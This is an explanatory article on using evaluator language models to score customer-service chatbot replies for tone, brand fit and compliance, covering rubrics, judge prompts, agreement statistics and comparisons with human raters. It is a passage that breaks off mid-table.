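# Automated scoring of chatbot replies for tone, brand fit and compliance

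## How an evaluator model scores a chatbot reply

Companies that let a chatbot answer their customers often use a second language model to check the answers. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce and classify text. The second model, called a judge, evaluator model or model-based grader, receives the chatbot's reply and a rubric, which contains written criteria and score definitions. It returns a score or a label. Researchers call this method "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model.

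The usual argument for automated scoring is the volume of conversations. In the financial industry, specialists who could read the transcripts are expensive and already have other work, according to *Judging AI with AI*, a 2025 primer by analysts at the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG). Without automated tests, a team waits for complaints, reproduces each fault by hand and hopes that the repair has broken nothing else, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The need continues after launch because suppliers update their models, developers adjust the prompts (the written instructions a model works from), and customers ask things nobody tested, as Microsoft's skohlmeier (2026) points out in *Generally Available*. Anthropic and Microsoft sell models and evaluation tools, so they have an interest in this argument, but it is hard to see how else a company would read many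 thousands of conversations.

Programs could score text long before evaluator models existed, mostly by counting the words a reply shares with a reference answer. Cooray, Sumanathilaka and Raju (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?*, note that such measures often capture only surface similarity. "Your booking is refundable" and "your booking is not refundable" share nearly every word but have opposite meanings.

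### Tone, brand fit and compliance

In an invented example, a guest asks a hotel's chatbot to cancel her stay the evening before she is due to arrive. The hotel's policy allows a full refund up to 48 hours before arrival and nothing after that. The chatbot answers, "I'm so sorry your trip fell through, Ms Adler. I've cancelled your stay, and you'll see the full €240 back on your card within five days. Dial 0 for our reservations desk if you need anything else."

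The reply's tone, or how it sounds to its reader, is warm and clear. Brand fit is how well a reply matches the company's written description of its voice, wording and positioning. If the hotel's style guide asks for surnames, short sentences and no exclamation marks, the reply fits. Compliance means following the company's rules and the law, and a reply can fail by omitting something required or including something forbidden. Suppose the hotel requires every cancellation message to say how to reach the reservations desk and forbids promising refunds that its policy rules out. The reply includes the contact details but also promises a forbidden refund.

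A judge needs different material to score tone, brand fit and compliance. For tone, the reply and the conversation are usually enough, though the company still has to decide what tone it wants, which may not be warmth. Laerdal's *Scaling Expert judgment with Large Language Models (LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) describes a judge for simulated hospital patients, used in medical training, that fails a patient for being too polite and accommodating for the situation. Brand fit requires the style guide. Compliance requires the relevant rules, since the refund promise is a violation only because of a document that appears in neither the guest's messages nor the reply.

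Commercial tools score some of these questions separately. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers ready-made judge metrics on its Bedrock service, and AWS's *Use metrics to understand model performance* lists separate metrics for professional style and tone, correctness, following instructions and harmfulness. None of them covers the hotel's cancellation rule, so a company has to write that criterion itself.

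### Word lists, guard models and general judges

The cheapest scorer is a fixed rule in code, such as a search for a forbidden word or a required phrase. Anthropic's developer documentation ranks this as the best grading method where a task allows it, because it is fast and highly reliable, but says that many tasks do not. In the hotel example, a search for "Dial 0" is enough to check for the required line. But a ban on the word "refund" would block correct explanations that no refund is due, and it would pass the offending reply, which promises the money "back on your card" without using the word.

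Code can also check records instead of wording. Anthropic outlines a test for a support agent (a chatbot that can take actions as well as talk) in which code confirms that the agent verified the customer's identity, issued a refund of no more than 100 dollars, sent a confirmation and finished within ten turns. A hotel could compare each refund in its payment system with the terms of the booking and catch every improper payment. This check would miss refunds that the chatbot had promised but the hotel had not yet paid.

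Guard models are language models trained to label text as allowed or forbidden under a set of rules, which typically cover things like threats, sexual content or instructions for crime. They are often small enough to run on every message. A courteous refund promise fits none of the usual categories, so a general-purpose guard model would let it through. To catch such promises, the hotel would have to train a guard model on its own policy or use one that accepts written rules when it runs.

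A general model with a rubric is the most adaptable scorer, since changing the rule means editing a paragraph. Anthropic notes that the model's verdicts can vary between runs and cost more than code checks, and that the model must be calibrated against human graders. It recommends using code where possible, models where necessary, and people to validate the result. Companies can also use the methods together, as in Microsoft's Foundry platform, which Microsoft describes as having live controls that combine fixed rules, trained classifiers and model judgments.

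### What goes into the prompt

A scoring run starts with a judge prompt template, which has gaps for the material that changes from case to case. The software always fills in the customer's message and the chatbot's reply. It may also add earlier turns of the conversation, the relevant policy, and a reference answer (one that somebody has already approved).

The judge may need the earlier turns of a conversation to score a reply correctly. In the hotel case, the guest may have given her arrival date three messages back, and the judge also needs today's date to count the hours. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that the judge had trouble locating the assistant's previous answer when they split two-turn conversations into separate prompts. Showing the complete conversation in one prompt greatly reduced the problem.

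Then comes the rubric. A short one for the hotel might look like this:

| Criterion | Definition | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | 1 = rude or dismissive; 3 = polite but flat; 5 = warm and clear | 1 to 5, with a reason |
| Brand fit | 1 = ignores the style guide; 3 = departs from it once or twice; 5 = follows it throughout | 1 to 5, with a reason |
| Required content | Pass if the reply explains how to reach the reservations desk | Pass or fail |
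| Forbidden content | Fail if the reply promises a refund that the attached cancellation policy rules out for this booking | Pass, fail or unknown, with the sentence at issue |

Most practical advice on rubrics concerns vagueness. LSEG's rule of thumb is that if an expert cannot tell a 2 from a 3, a model is unlikely to do better. In a small LSEG test that supports this, a judge model and one expert each rated the relevance of the same 100 chatbot replies as 1, 2 or 3. The model matched the expert on 27 of the 30 replies the expert rated 1 and 44 of the 53 rated 3, but only 9 of the 17 rated 2. LSEG suggests rewriting the prompt or dropping the middle category.

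In *Using LLM-as-a-judge for an automated and versatile evaluation*, a tutorial from the AI company Hugging Face, Roucher started with a loose scale from 0 to 10, then switched to four described levels and had the evaluator model write a rationale before giving the number. The correlation between the model's scores and human scores rose from 0.567 to 0.843. This large gain was measured on 28 examples, all chosen because two human raters had agreed on them. Roucher also changed several things at once, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of them.

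Anthropic advises using a separate judge for each criterion rather than one judge for all of them. This seems sensible for a reply like the hotel's, if only because the charm of the first sentence could make up for the second in a single overall score.

### The judge with and without the policy

AWS's *Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.0* contains the full prompts that Bedrock sends to one judge model, so we can work out how that model would score the hotel's reply. The judge uses the tone prompt to rate whether the text would suit a corporate memo, and the prompt gives seven flawed versions of a sentence about a meeting as examples. The judge is also instructed to ignore whether the text is true, so "a patently incorrect or irrelevant answer" still gets the top rating if the language is right. That is reasonable for a tone score, but it means a high score doesn't show whether the reply is right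 about the refund.

The other ready-made metrics would probably not help either. Under the faithfulness prompt, a reply fails only if it clearly contradicts the supplied context, or if the task required it to stay within that context. With no policy in the prompt, there is nothing to contradict. Under the instruction-following prompt, the judge checks whether the reply did what the customer asked, and the guest asked to cancel. The helpfulness prompt tells the judge to reward solving the customer's problem, and the harmfulness prompt tells it to look for insults, violence and similar content. The correctness prompt for cases without a reference answer still mentions a reference response, although the template has no place for one. A judge using that prompt has only its general knowledge of hotels to go on, and many hotels do give refunds.

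Once the policy text, the arrival date and today's date are in the prompt, the judge only has to compare the reply with them. Free cancellation ended 48 hours before arrival and the guest arrives tomorrow, but the reply promises a full refund, so the verdict should be a fail. The judge can still misapply the policy even with the text in the prompt. Anthropic recommends letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, and a judge without the policy should do so here. Under a plain pass-or-fail rubric, a judge that lacks evidence can easily pass the reply.

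Zheng and colleagues found a similar effect in mathematics. They had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten maths questions, presenting each pair in both orders, which made 20 trials. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 trials. It did so in 6 when the prompt asked it to solve the problem first, and in 3 when the prompt included a reference answer that GPT-4 had generated beforehand. In at least one of the failures, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately, but the answer it was shown had misled it. The hotel's case is harder in one respect, because a model can work out the answer to a maths problem but can't work out a particular hotel's cancellation terms by reasoning.

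Somebody therefore has to supply the judge with the source material. LSEG notes that the judge usually runs downstream of the chatbot and, where data are confidential, may have access to only part of what the chatbot used. A chatbot could look up a policy, ignore it, and then be scored by a judge that never received the policy page.

### From verdicts to a decision

The judge's output takes one of a few forms. According to Microsoft's documentation, custom evaluators can return a whole number on a scale such as 1 to 5, a decimal on a range such as 0 to 1, or true or false. With most of the Bedrock prompts, the judge writes an explanation and then a label, which software converts to a number, so that "completely yes" on tone becomes a 4 on a scale from 0 to 4. Laerdal's judge returns a pass or a fail with a justification that quotes the conversation, so an expert can quickly check whether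 the conversation supports the verdict.

The company then has to combine the verdicts. Anthropic describes a weighted total that must reach a threshold, a strict rule under which every check must pass, and mixtures of the two. Microsoft's rubric evaluators use weights and a pass threshold between 0 and 1. The choice of method can determine whether a reply passes. When the scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the hotel's reply earns 1 each for tone, brand fit and the reservations desk, and 0 for the refund promise. With equal weights the total is 0.75, so the reply would pass a threshold of 0.7 but fail the strict rule.

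Anthropic favours partial credit for tasks with several parts, arguing that an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit helps developers see whether a chatbot is improving. A weighted total is much harder to defend as evidence of compliance, because a polite tone does not make up for a compliance breach. An evaluator can avoid this problem by averaging tone and brand fit only after a reply has passed every compliance check.

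One of the three main ways companies use the scores is to test a new version of a chatbot before release. Developers run a fixed set of conversations through the new version and compare its scores with the old version's. Anthropic expects tests of behaviour that already works to pass nearly 100 percent of the time, so any drop is a warning. Microsoft's *Custom graders in Copilot Studio* describes graders for which a company writes out what its agent must and must not do and attaches pass and fail labels. The company then uses the results as quality gates.

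Evaluator models are also used to monitor live conversations. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available* (2026) announces a service that samples and scores them, and Laerdal sends its evaluator's verdicts to dashboards and alerts. Microsoft (2026) calls it wasteful to score every live conversation and risky to score none, and its software picks out the ones likely to be most informative. This is a good way to find faults but a poor way to estimate how common they are, because the selected conversations are not typical. Even a random sample needs a correction for the evaluator model's mistakes.

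The remaining use is a live gate, an automated check that holds back a reply before the customer sees it. Microsoft (2026) has announced an open standard for placing controls at the points where an agent can fail. In monitoring, a wrong flag wastes a minute of a reviewer's time, but at a gate it leaves a customer waiting for an answer that was fine. A missed violation reaches the customer in both cases, but with a gate the company may believe it has dealt with the problem.

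### Where the method came from

*G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), posted by a Microsoft team in March, was one of two papers from the first half of 2023 that did much to establish model-based grading. The team gave GPT-4 a task description and a criterion such as coherence, had it write the evaluation steps, and asked it to fill in a form with a score from 1 to 5.

Two things about the raw scores bothered them. One number, often 3, tended to dominate, and the model nearly always gave whole numbers, so many texts tied. Their remedy uses the fact that a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or number. If the permitted scores are s₁ to sₙ and the model gives each the probability p(sᵢ), the final score is the probability-weighted sum:

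score = p(s₁) × s₁ + p(s₂) × s₂ + … + p(sₙ) × sₙ

If a judge assigns 60 percent probability to a tone score of 4, 30 percent to 5 and 10 percent to 3, the weighted average is 2.4 + 1.5 + 0.3 = 4.2. GPT-4 did not expose its probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues asked for each score 20 times and used the frequencies instead.

On a set of news summaries, the method reached an average rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. This was the best result at the time, but the method was still far from interchangeable with a human rater. The weighting raised the correlation slightly with GPT-4, from 0.502 to 0.514, and more with the weaker GPT-3.5, from 0.346 to 0.401. Researchers still use the weighting. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) applies it on a scale from 0 to 100, where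 a judge that assigns 60 percent probability to 30 and 40 percent to 40 gives a score of 34.

For a compliance rule, if a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the weighted sum is the probability of a pass. The company has to choose the probability below which a reply is flagged.

Zheng and colleagues gave the method its name in June 2023. They described three forms of it, in which the model chooses the better of two answers, scores a single answer, or grades an answer against a reference. To check the model judges, they collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers to 80 two-turn questions, and sampled another 3,000 votes from the public website Chatbot Arena. In the first set of votes, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85 percent of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 81 percent of the time.

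People often quote this result as "over 80 percent agreement", but that figure leaves out ties and cases in which GPT-4's verdict changed when the two answers swapped places. When ties are included and those inconsistent verdicts count as ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 66 percent of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 63 percent of the time. The order and length of the answers also affected the model judges' verdicts. A more relevant limitation for compliance is that the human voters were choosing the answer they preferred, and Zheng and colleagues write that their study "largely neglects safety".

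### Counting right and wrong verdicts

To test whether a judge catches violations, a company needs replies with known correct labels, or at least expert labels. Suppose experts have read 1,000 of the hotel's replies and found 50 that break a rule. The prevalence of violations, their true share of all replies, is then 5 percent. The judge flags 20 replies, 15 of them correctly.

| | Breaks a rule | Complies | Total |
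|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Judge passes it | 35 | 945 | 980 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are right: 15 + 945 out of 1,000, or 96 percent.

*Recall*, also known as sensitivity, is the share of real violations that the judge flags: 15 of 50, or 30 percent.

*Specificity* is the share of compliant replies that the judge passes: 945 of 950, or about 99.5 percent.

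*Precision* is the share of the judge's flags that are real violations: 15 of 20, or 75 percent.

*Cohen's kappa* measures how much two raters, here the judge and the experts, agree beyond what chance would produce. The judge flags 2 percent of the replies and the experts flag 5 percent. If their decisions were independent, both would flag the same reply 0.1 percent of the time (0.02 × 0.05) and both would pass it 93.1 percent of the time (0.98 × 0.95), so chance agreement is 93.2 percent. Kappa is the observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.96 − 0.932) / (1 − 0.932), or about 0.41. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

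The same formula works for two human experts and is worth applying to them first. LSEG observes that when people disagree, the criteria may be unclear, and recommends refining the criteria before relying on a judge at scale.

The judge has an accuracy of 96 percent but a recall of only 30 percent. Its accuracy is high because 950 of the 1,000 replies were compliant, and compliant replies are usually easy to pass. A program that passed every reply would have an accuracy of 95 percent, with a recall and kappa of zero. OpenAI's *Graders* warns of a related problem in training, where a model can do well by guessing the label that makes up most of the data.

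Accuracy also depends on the share of replies that are violations, even when the judge's recall and specificity stay the same. It drops to about 65 percent if half of the replies are violations. If only 1 percent are, it rises to almost 99 percent, but precision falls to about 37 percent, so most flags are false alarms. Microsoft reports that its custom graders exceeded 98 percent accuracy across 540 conversations when the instructions and labels were clear. To interpret that figure, a reader needs to know how many of the conversations should have failed. If fewer than one in fifty should have, a grader that passed everything would also have exceeded 98 percent.

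The second row of the table shows how reliable a passing score is. The judge passed 980 replies, and 35 of them (3.6 percent) broke a rule, compared with 5 percent of all replies before scoring.

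## Tone and brand fit: judges compared with human raters

Recall and precision require an answer key, which tone lacks. Researchers can check the hotel's cancellation policy to see whether its chatbot promised a forbidden refund, but no document establishes whether "I'm so sorry your trip fell through" is warm or overdone. They therefore ask people to rate the same replies and measure how closely the judge's ratings follow theirs. A good result shows that the judge reproduces those people's opinions about that kind of text. If the people disagree with each other, there is little consensus for the judge to reproduce, and a low figure may be due as much to a vague question as to a bad judge.

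*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that how well a judge's scores correlated with human scores varied by task. Five people from the research team's lab served as raters, and three of them scored a sample of work from each of three tasks without knowing the judge's scores. The correlation between the judge's scores and the average human score was 0.575 for image generation, but only 0.171 for outreach messages and 0.156 for made-up acronyms. The paper calls human agreement "the practical ceiling for an automated scorer" on rubrics this subjective.

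The true ceiling is somewhat higher than the agreement between two people. Suppose each person's score is a shared opinion plus an individual error, and the errors are independent and equally large. If the correlation between two people is r, a judge that captured the shared opinion perfectly would have these correlations:

with one person: √r

with the average of three people: √(3r / (1 + 2r))

For r = 0.36, that gives 0.6 and about 0.79. A judge can therefore agree with people "as well as they agree with each other", a common way to report success, and still fall well short of the best possible result. The comparison also slightly favors the judge when researchers compare it with an average of several people but compare the people with each other one at a time, because averaging removes some of the human error.

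### Single qualities and overall preference

People who disagree about the tone of a reply may see the same qualities in it but value them differently. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *JudgeProfile*, using 50,013 pairs of replies from 17 public datasets. Many of the team work at Meta, which develops language models. They had 21 models choose the better reply in each pair and, in separate prompts, pick the reply with more of each of 87 qualities, including warmth, politeness and directness. They asked about each quality twice, swapping the order of the replies, and normally kept an answer only if it was the same both times.

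Two small models chose the second reply about 80 percent of the time whatever it contained, so the team left them out of the main analysis. The other 19 agreed on single qualities in 85.9 percent of the usable comparisons even when they had chosen different winners. Random answers would agree half the time. The results for qualities that matter to a company's tone were uneven:

| Quality | Agreement between models that chose different winners | Share of comparisons that were usable |
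|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 89.6% | 5.3% |
| Warmth | 89.5% | 16.3% |
| Politeness | 88.9% | 14.2% |
| Formality | 86.8% | 22.1% |
| Directness | 83.7% | 29.6% |
| Respectfulness | 72.4% | 12.3% |
| Clarity | 71.9% | 29.6% |

The last column affects how much weight the other columns deserve. For warmth, both models gave a clear and repeatable answer in only about one comparison in six. In the rest, at least one model reported no difference or changed its answer when the order of the replies was reversed.

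When Cao and colleagues used a single reading of each pair, the models agreed on 76.5 percent of the qualities and 76.7 percent of the overall choices, so agreement was no longer higher for single qualities. Counting a missing answer as a separate answer reversed the original advantage, with a kappa of 0.425 for qualities and 0.491 for overall choices. So models agree about warmth when one reply is plainly warmer, but splitting a judgment into qualities doesn't remove the disagreement about close cases. A company that scores each reply once can expect agreement closer to the single-reading result.

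Seven people also rated 23 of the pairs. They agreed on 62.1 percent of overall choices and 92.3 percent of the qualities. This agreement is close to a best case, because the team picked pairs with obvious differences and asked about only two or three qualities for each. The raters gave their overall choice first, which may have influenced their later answers.

On the same 23 pairs, the models' majority answer matched the people's on 54 of 55 questions about qualities, and the people were tied on the other one. On overall preference, the majorities matched in only 13 of the 22 pairs where the people had a majority.

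In one of those pairs, the user had written that they were going to see *Batman Begins* the next day. One reply summarised the film, and the other called that a great plan and hoped the user would enjoy it. All seven people found the second reply warmer, as did every model that gave a consistent answer. Five people preferred the warmer reply and one preferred the summary, but the models preferred the summary by 12 to 9. Warmth counted for less in the models' preferences than in the people's. If a company asks its judge for one overall tone score, the model determines how much warmth counts towards that score.

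Other comparisons also suggest that models agree with people more on narrow questions about tone than on broad ones. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), models and people agreed on tone and style fit in 88 percent of cases, with a kappa of 0.75. On persona consistency, which is closer to brand fit, they agreed in 63.5 percent, with a kappa of 0.46. People agreed with each other about as often on that question, in 67 percent of cases with a kappa of 0.43. All these figures are averages, and results varied widely around them.

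*LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) is closer to customer service, comparing GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human raters on telecom and retail conversations. It concludes that the judges' reliability depends on the metric and the evaluation setup. A company therefore can't assume that a judge validated for politeness also works for empathy, or that the validation still holds after the prompt changes.

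### Politeness and missing context

In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a model called GPT Luna 5.6 to judge politeness in an experiment where language models played Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles and accusations. The judge sorted remarks into four types from a linguistic theory by Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson. "Bald on-record" remarks are blunt, "positive politeness" appeals to friendliness or solidarity, "negative politeness" is meant to impose less on the listener, and "off-record" remarks only hint at the point.

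Two of the researchers classified 52 remarks and agreed on 43. On those 43, the judge matched them 91 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.88. This is a strong result, but the set is easy because it leaves out the nine remarks on which the researchers disagreed.

The judge did less well on 135 remarks from an outside dataset of feedback on things like recitals and presentations, with 70 percent accuracy and a kappa of 0.59. It found all 31 blunt remarks but only 1 of 14 indirect criticisms.

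Li and colleagues attribute the misses to information that the prompt left out. The people who labelled the outside remarks knew what each speaker privately thought of the performance. Telling a performer "It was interesting" could be mild praise, but it is a veiled criticism if the speaker privately gave the recital 0 out of 3. This explanation is plausible, and adding the private scores to the prompt would test it.

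The tone of many customer service remarks depends on context. "As I mentioned, the form is on our website" is neutral in a first exchange but curt to a customer who has just said that the form doesn't load. "We've passed on your feedback" may sound attentive to an outsider, but the company's staff know that nobody reads the feedback. Seeing the earlier turns would help a judge with the first example, but the second would require someone to write down what the staff know.

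The same experiment shows a risk in rewarding gentle language. Li and colleagues had a model rewrite remarks in each of the four styles, and two researchers checked whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. Both thought that 11 of the 13 rewrites using positive politeness did, but only 1 of the 13 using hints. The researchers often disagreed about meaning (kappa = 0.14), so the exact numbers are unreliable, but the difference is large. A hotel chatbot that changes "This booking can't be refunded" to "Late changes can be tricky" may score higher for tone but leave the guest expecting a refund.

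### Empathy ratings from experts and crowdworkers

Empathy matters in complaints and cancellations. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares how three experts, three language models and a group of online crowdworkers rated empathy in 200 real conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The raters answered 21 questions from four rating schemes, with 50 conversations for each scheme.

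The team measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which suits scales because a gap of one point counts much less than a gap of four:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between two raters' scores) / (average squared gap expected if their scores were paired at random)

As with the unweighted version, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

Across the 21 questions, the median weighted kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowdworkers. The model's result is good but slightly inflated, because Kumar and colleagues compared the model with the median of the three expert scores, which is steadier than the individual scores they used to compare the experts with each other.

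The questions differed more than the medians suggest:

| Question about the supporter | Expert with expert | Experts with model |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraged the other person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Gave unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Showed understanding by paraphrasing | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Dismissed the other person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 |

Experts generally agreed more about things visible in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice, than about whether a reply conveyed understanding. The model mostly followed the same pattern. Its worst result was on dismissing emotions, which is probably the fault a complaints department would most want to catch. A good average therefore doesn't guarantee a good result on the criterion that matters, though fifty conversations are too few to say much about why the model did worst on this one.

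Kumar and colleagues also show how easily the choice of pass mark can distort a comparison. They compared an expert with the crowdworkers on one seven-point question, turning the scores into passes and fails at every possible cut-off. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number out of 100, ranged from 45 to 94.7 depending on the cut-off, so a supplier could quote the highest figure from the same ratings.

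It is also unclear whose opinion the judge should reproduce. The crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. The people who had received the support also rated some of it, and on six of nine questions their ratings were closer to the crowdworkers' than to the experts'. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowdworkers and recipients were both simply generous. Still, a company that wants satisfied customers has reason to be wary of tuning its judge to experts alone.

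### A judge that gives nearly everything a 5

A judge can track human opinion on ordinary replies and lose it on the best ones. She, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *EmplifAI*, had several models write short, supportive conversations in Japanese for patients with chronic illnesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 100 conversations from each model from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. For four of the models, three crowdworkers also rated each conversation. The two strongest models scored as follows:

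| Criterion | GPT-o3-pro, judge | GPT-o3-pro, people | DeepSeek model, judge | DeepSeek model, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General empathy | 5.00 | 4.03 | 4.25 | 4.04 |
| Fluency | 4.97 | 4.57 | 4.11 | 4.48 |
| Harmlessness | 5.00 | 4.21 | 4.32 | 4.30 |
| Sense of security | 5.00 | 3.87 | 4.27 | 3.99 |

For the DeepSeek model and the two weaker ones, the judge's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.37 to 0.79. For GPT-o3-pro, the correlations were between −0.04 and 0.16 on four criteria. On the other three, the judge gave every conversation a 5, so the correlation was undefined.

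The weak correlation is partly because the judge's scores barely vary. But people still found some of these conversations better than others, and a judge that gives them all a 5 can't help anyone find the worse ones. The judge also scored GPT-o3-pro about 0.7 points higher than the DeepSeek model on harmlessness and sense of security, while people scored the DeepSeek model about a tenth of a point higher on both. The human difference is small enough that it may be chance, but the human scores show no lead for GPT-o3-pro.

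The researchers read the conversations on which the judge and the human raters differed most. GPT-o3-pro was polite and constructive, and quick to suggest what the patient could do next. The human raters wanted the patient's distress acknowledged first, and some of the advice could have put more pressure on someone already struggling. When the researchers asked Gemini to explain its scores, it cited formality, accurate information and suitable advice. A model's explanation of its scores is weak evidence of how it reached them, but this one fits what the researchers found in the conversations.

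The researchers also suspect that Gemini 2.5 Flash was too weak to assess a more capable model. Newer judges may do better, but chatbots have improved too, and a company's replies will often be good enough that their scores cluster near the top of a five-point scale.

### Brand fit: the Aegix Pulse experiment

Researchers have studied brand fit less than politeness or empathy. The most informative experiment comes from Zhao, Chen and Chen (2026), in *AEGIX PULSE*. All three work for Aegix Insight, which develops the Aegix Pulse system for writing social media posts, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. But they fixed the hypotheses, tasks, judge prompt and analysis in advance, and they published results that did not favour the product. The test used Chinese posts for online sellers rather than chatbot replies, but the judge's task of comparing a text with a description of a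 brand's voice is much the same.

The team wrote 96 synthetic tasks for 12 invented brands. A model from DeepSeek wrote posts for each task under four conditions, each adding something to the one before:

- the user's request and factual source material alone
- a description of the task, including its audience and goal
- a brand profile with the brand's positioning, tone and wording rules
- notes on the style of the brand's successful past posts

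For 48 of the tasks, the model also revised a post twice, once with only the post and the user's feedback, and once with the original task and brand information as well. This produced 864 posts in total. A different model, from the Qwen family, judged the posts in 1,440 evaluations and was not told which condition a post came from. Each evaluation ran three times, and one of the criteria was brand consistency, scored from 1 to 5.

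The judge was fairly stable. Its three brand consistency scores were within one point of each other 97 percent of the time, and their weighted agreement was 0.78. Adding the brand profile raised the average score by 0.16 points, from 4.18 to 4.33 (95 percent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.29). The p-value of 0.031 would be statistically significant for a single test, but the team was testing four hypotheses, which makes a chance result more likely. The correction they had chosen multiplies the smallest p-value by four, giving 0.122, which is above the usual limit of 0.05.

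Two people then independently reviewed 240 of the posts, covering 24 tasks. Their weighted kappa for brand consistency was 0, so they agreed no better than chance. Across all criteria, they differed by two or more points 129 times. The low kappa therefore can't be entirely due to nearly all scores being the same, which can lower kappa even when two people rarely differ by much. The reviewers also disagreed 120 times about whether a post broke a rule.

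A third person, who had not seen the earlier scores, assessed the 201 disputed posts. In the resulting human scores, adding the brand profile lowered brand consistency by 0.06 points, whereas the judge's score had risen by 0.16. The third reviewer's decisions produced a usable set of scores but did not show that another three people would have reached the same ones.

All 864 posts in the experiment also passed an automatic check against a list of forbidden expressions. Yet after the third reviewer's decisions, 63 of the 240 posts that people read (26 percent) contained at least one factual error or broken constraint. This figure doesn't estimate how often the finished product fails, because some of those posts came from conditions without the brand profile, and the team had switched off the product's own checking and repair step. But it shows that a post can avoid every forbidden phrase and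 still contain errors. Average brand consistency scores were above 4 in every condition, so a high brand score can't replace a factual check either.

### Stable scores and valid scores

A score is stable if the judge gives it again for the same text, and valid if it measures what the company wants to know. A stable score can still be invalid, just as a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is consistent but wrong.

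*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) measured judges' consistency and their agreement with human raters on the same texts. Two small models, acting as judges, each scored 300 answers from 0 to 100 three times. The first gave the same score all three times for 97.3 percent of the answers, and the second for 92.3 percent. Nine people rated the same answers and agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs. The judges' scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average human score, and were too high by an average of 23 and 9.5 points.

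These judges were old and small, and the answers covered subjects like mathematics and factual knowledge rather than tone, so the figures give little evidence of how well a current model would score a chatbot. The study is still useful because its human raters agreed with each other, which makes the gap between their scores and the judges' scores evidence against the judges. In the Aegix experiment, people disagreed with each other so much that their scores can't show whether the judge was right. Zhao and colleagues draw much the same conclusion, and say their results don't show that human judgment is more reliable than the judge's.

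A steady automated judge is attractive when human reviewers are inconsistent. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), a study of models that rate spoken conversations, reports that some human raters' averages for speech clarity were 1.11 points apart. It argues that fatigue and mood don't change a model's standards during a long project, but describes this as a gain in stability, not accuracy.

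### Can a consistent judge compare two versions?

A company that only wants to know whether the new version of its chatbot is better than the old one may not need a valid score for every reply. A consistent judge could be enough. If the judge always scores replies half a point too high, the error cancels out when the company subtracts one version's average from the other's.

Comparing two versions of a chatbot by a judge's scores works only if the judge's error is the same for both, and a change to the chatbot can change that error. Suppose the new version is given the style guide and starts repeating phrases from it. A judge with the same guide in its prompt might reward the repetition, while customers find it tiresome. Repeated tests would then consistently show a higher score for the new version, even though its replies were worse.

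The Aegix experiment offers four comparisons between versions. The first and last concern how well the posts matched or preserved the task, and the middle two concern brand consistency:

| Change | Judge, all tasks | People, 24 tasks | 95% interval for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task description added | +0.06 | −0.03 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Brand profile added | +0.16 | −0.06 | −0.29 to 0.17 |
| Notes on past posts added | −0.06 | +0.24 | −0.02 to 0.51 |
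| Task and brand information kept during revision | +0.29 | +0.19 | 0.00 to 0.54 |

The judge and the people agreed on the direction of only one change, but the human results are too imprecise to show that the judge was wrong. The human interval for the brand profile, from −0.29 to 0.17, just includes the judge's estimate of +0.16. The largest disagreement is on the notes on past posts, where the judge's estimate lies outside the human interval, though the judge's own interval, from −0.22 to 0.10, overlaps with it. The people also reviewed only a quarter of the initial tasks, so some of the difference could come from the choice of tasks. A company could not use these results to argue that the judge picks either the better or the worse version.

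EmplifAI gives the argument some support when the differences between models are large. The judge and the human raters ranked the four models in broadly similar order, with the two strong models above the two weak ones. But they disagreed on the order of the two strong models, and that comparison is closer to most chatbot updates, which make a small change to a system that already works well.

A consistent judge is still useful for detecting changes. If its scores shift after an update and nothing else has changed, the replies have probably changed in some way, and somebody should read a sample of them. Before treating the shift as an improvement, the company needs evidence that people prefer the version with the higher score. It could show staff or customers pairs of old and new replies in random order, without the judge's scores, and ask which they prefer.

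### Writing a rubric for tone and brand

A written rubric seems to help. In *RAVEL* (2026), a study of several kinds of writing task, the judge's preferences matched those of trained human raters 88 to 92 percent of the time. Agreement fell to between 72 and 78 percent without the rubric, and to between 76 and 82 percent with the rubric but without a list of traits.

For a company, the main lesson from the human comparisons is to replace "on brand" with features that two people could find in the text. Zhao and colleagues' brand consistency score covered positioning, tone, wording rules and limits on expression in a single number. Two reviewers could agree on every one of those and still give different totals, because one cared more about tone and the other about wording. The invented hotel could split its style guide like this:

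| Feature | Scored by | Example that passes | Example that fails |
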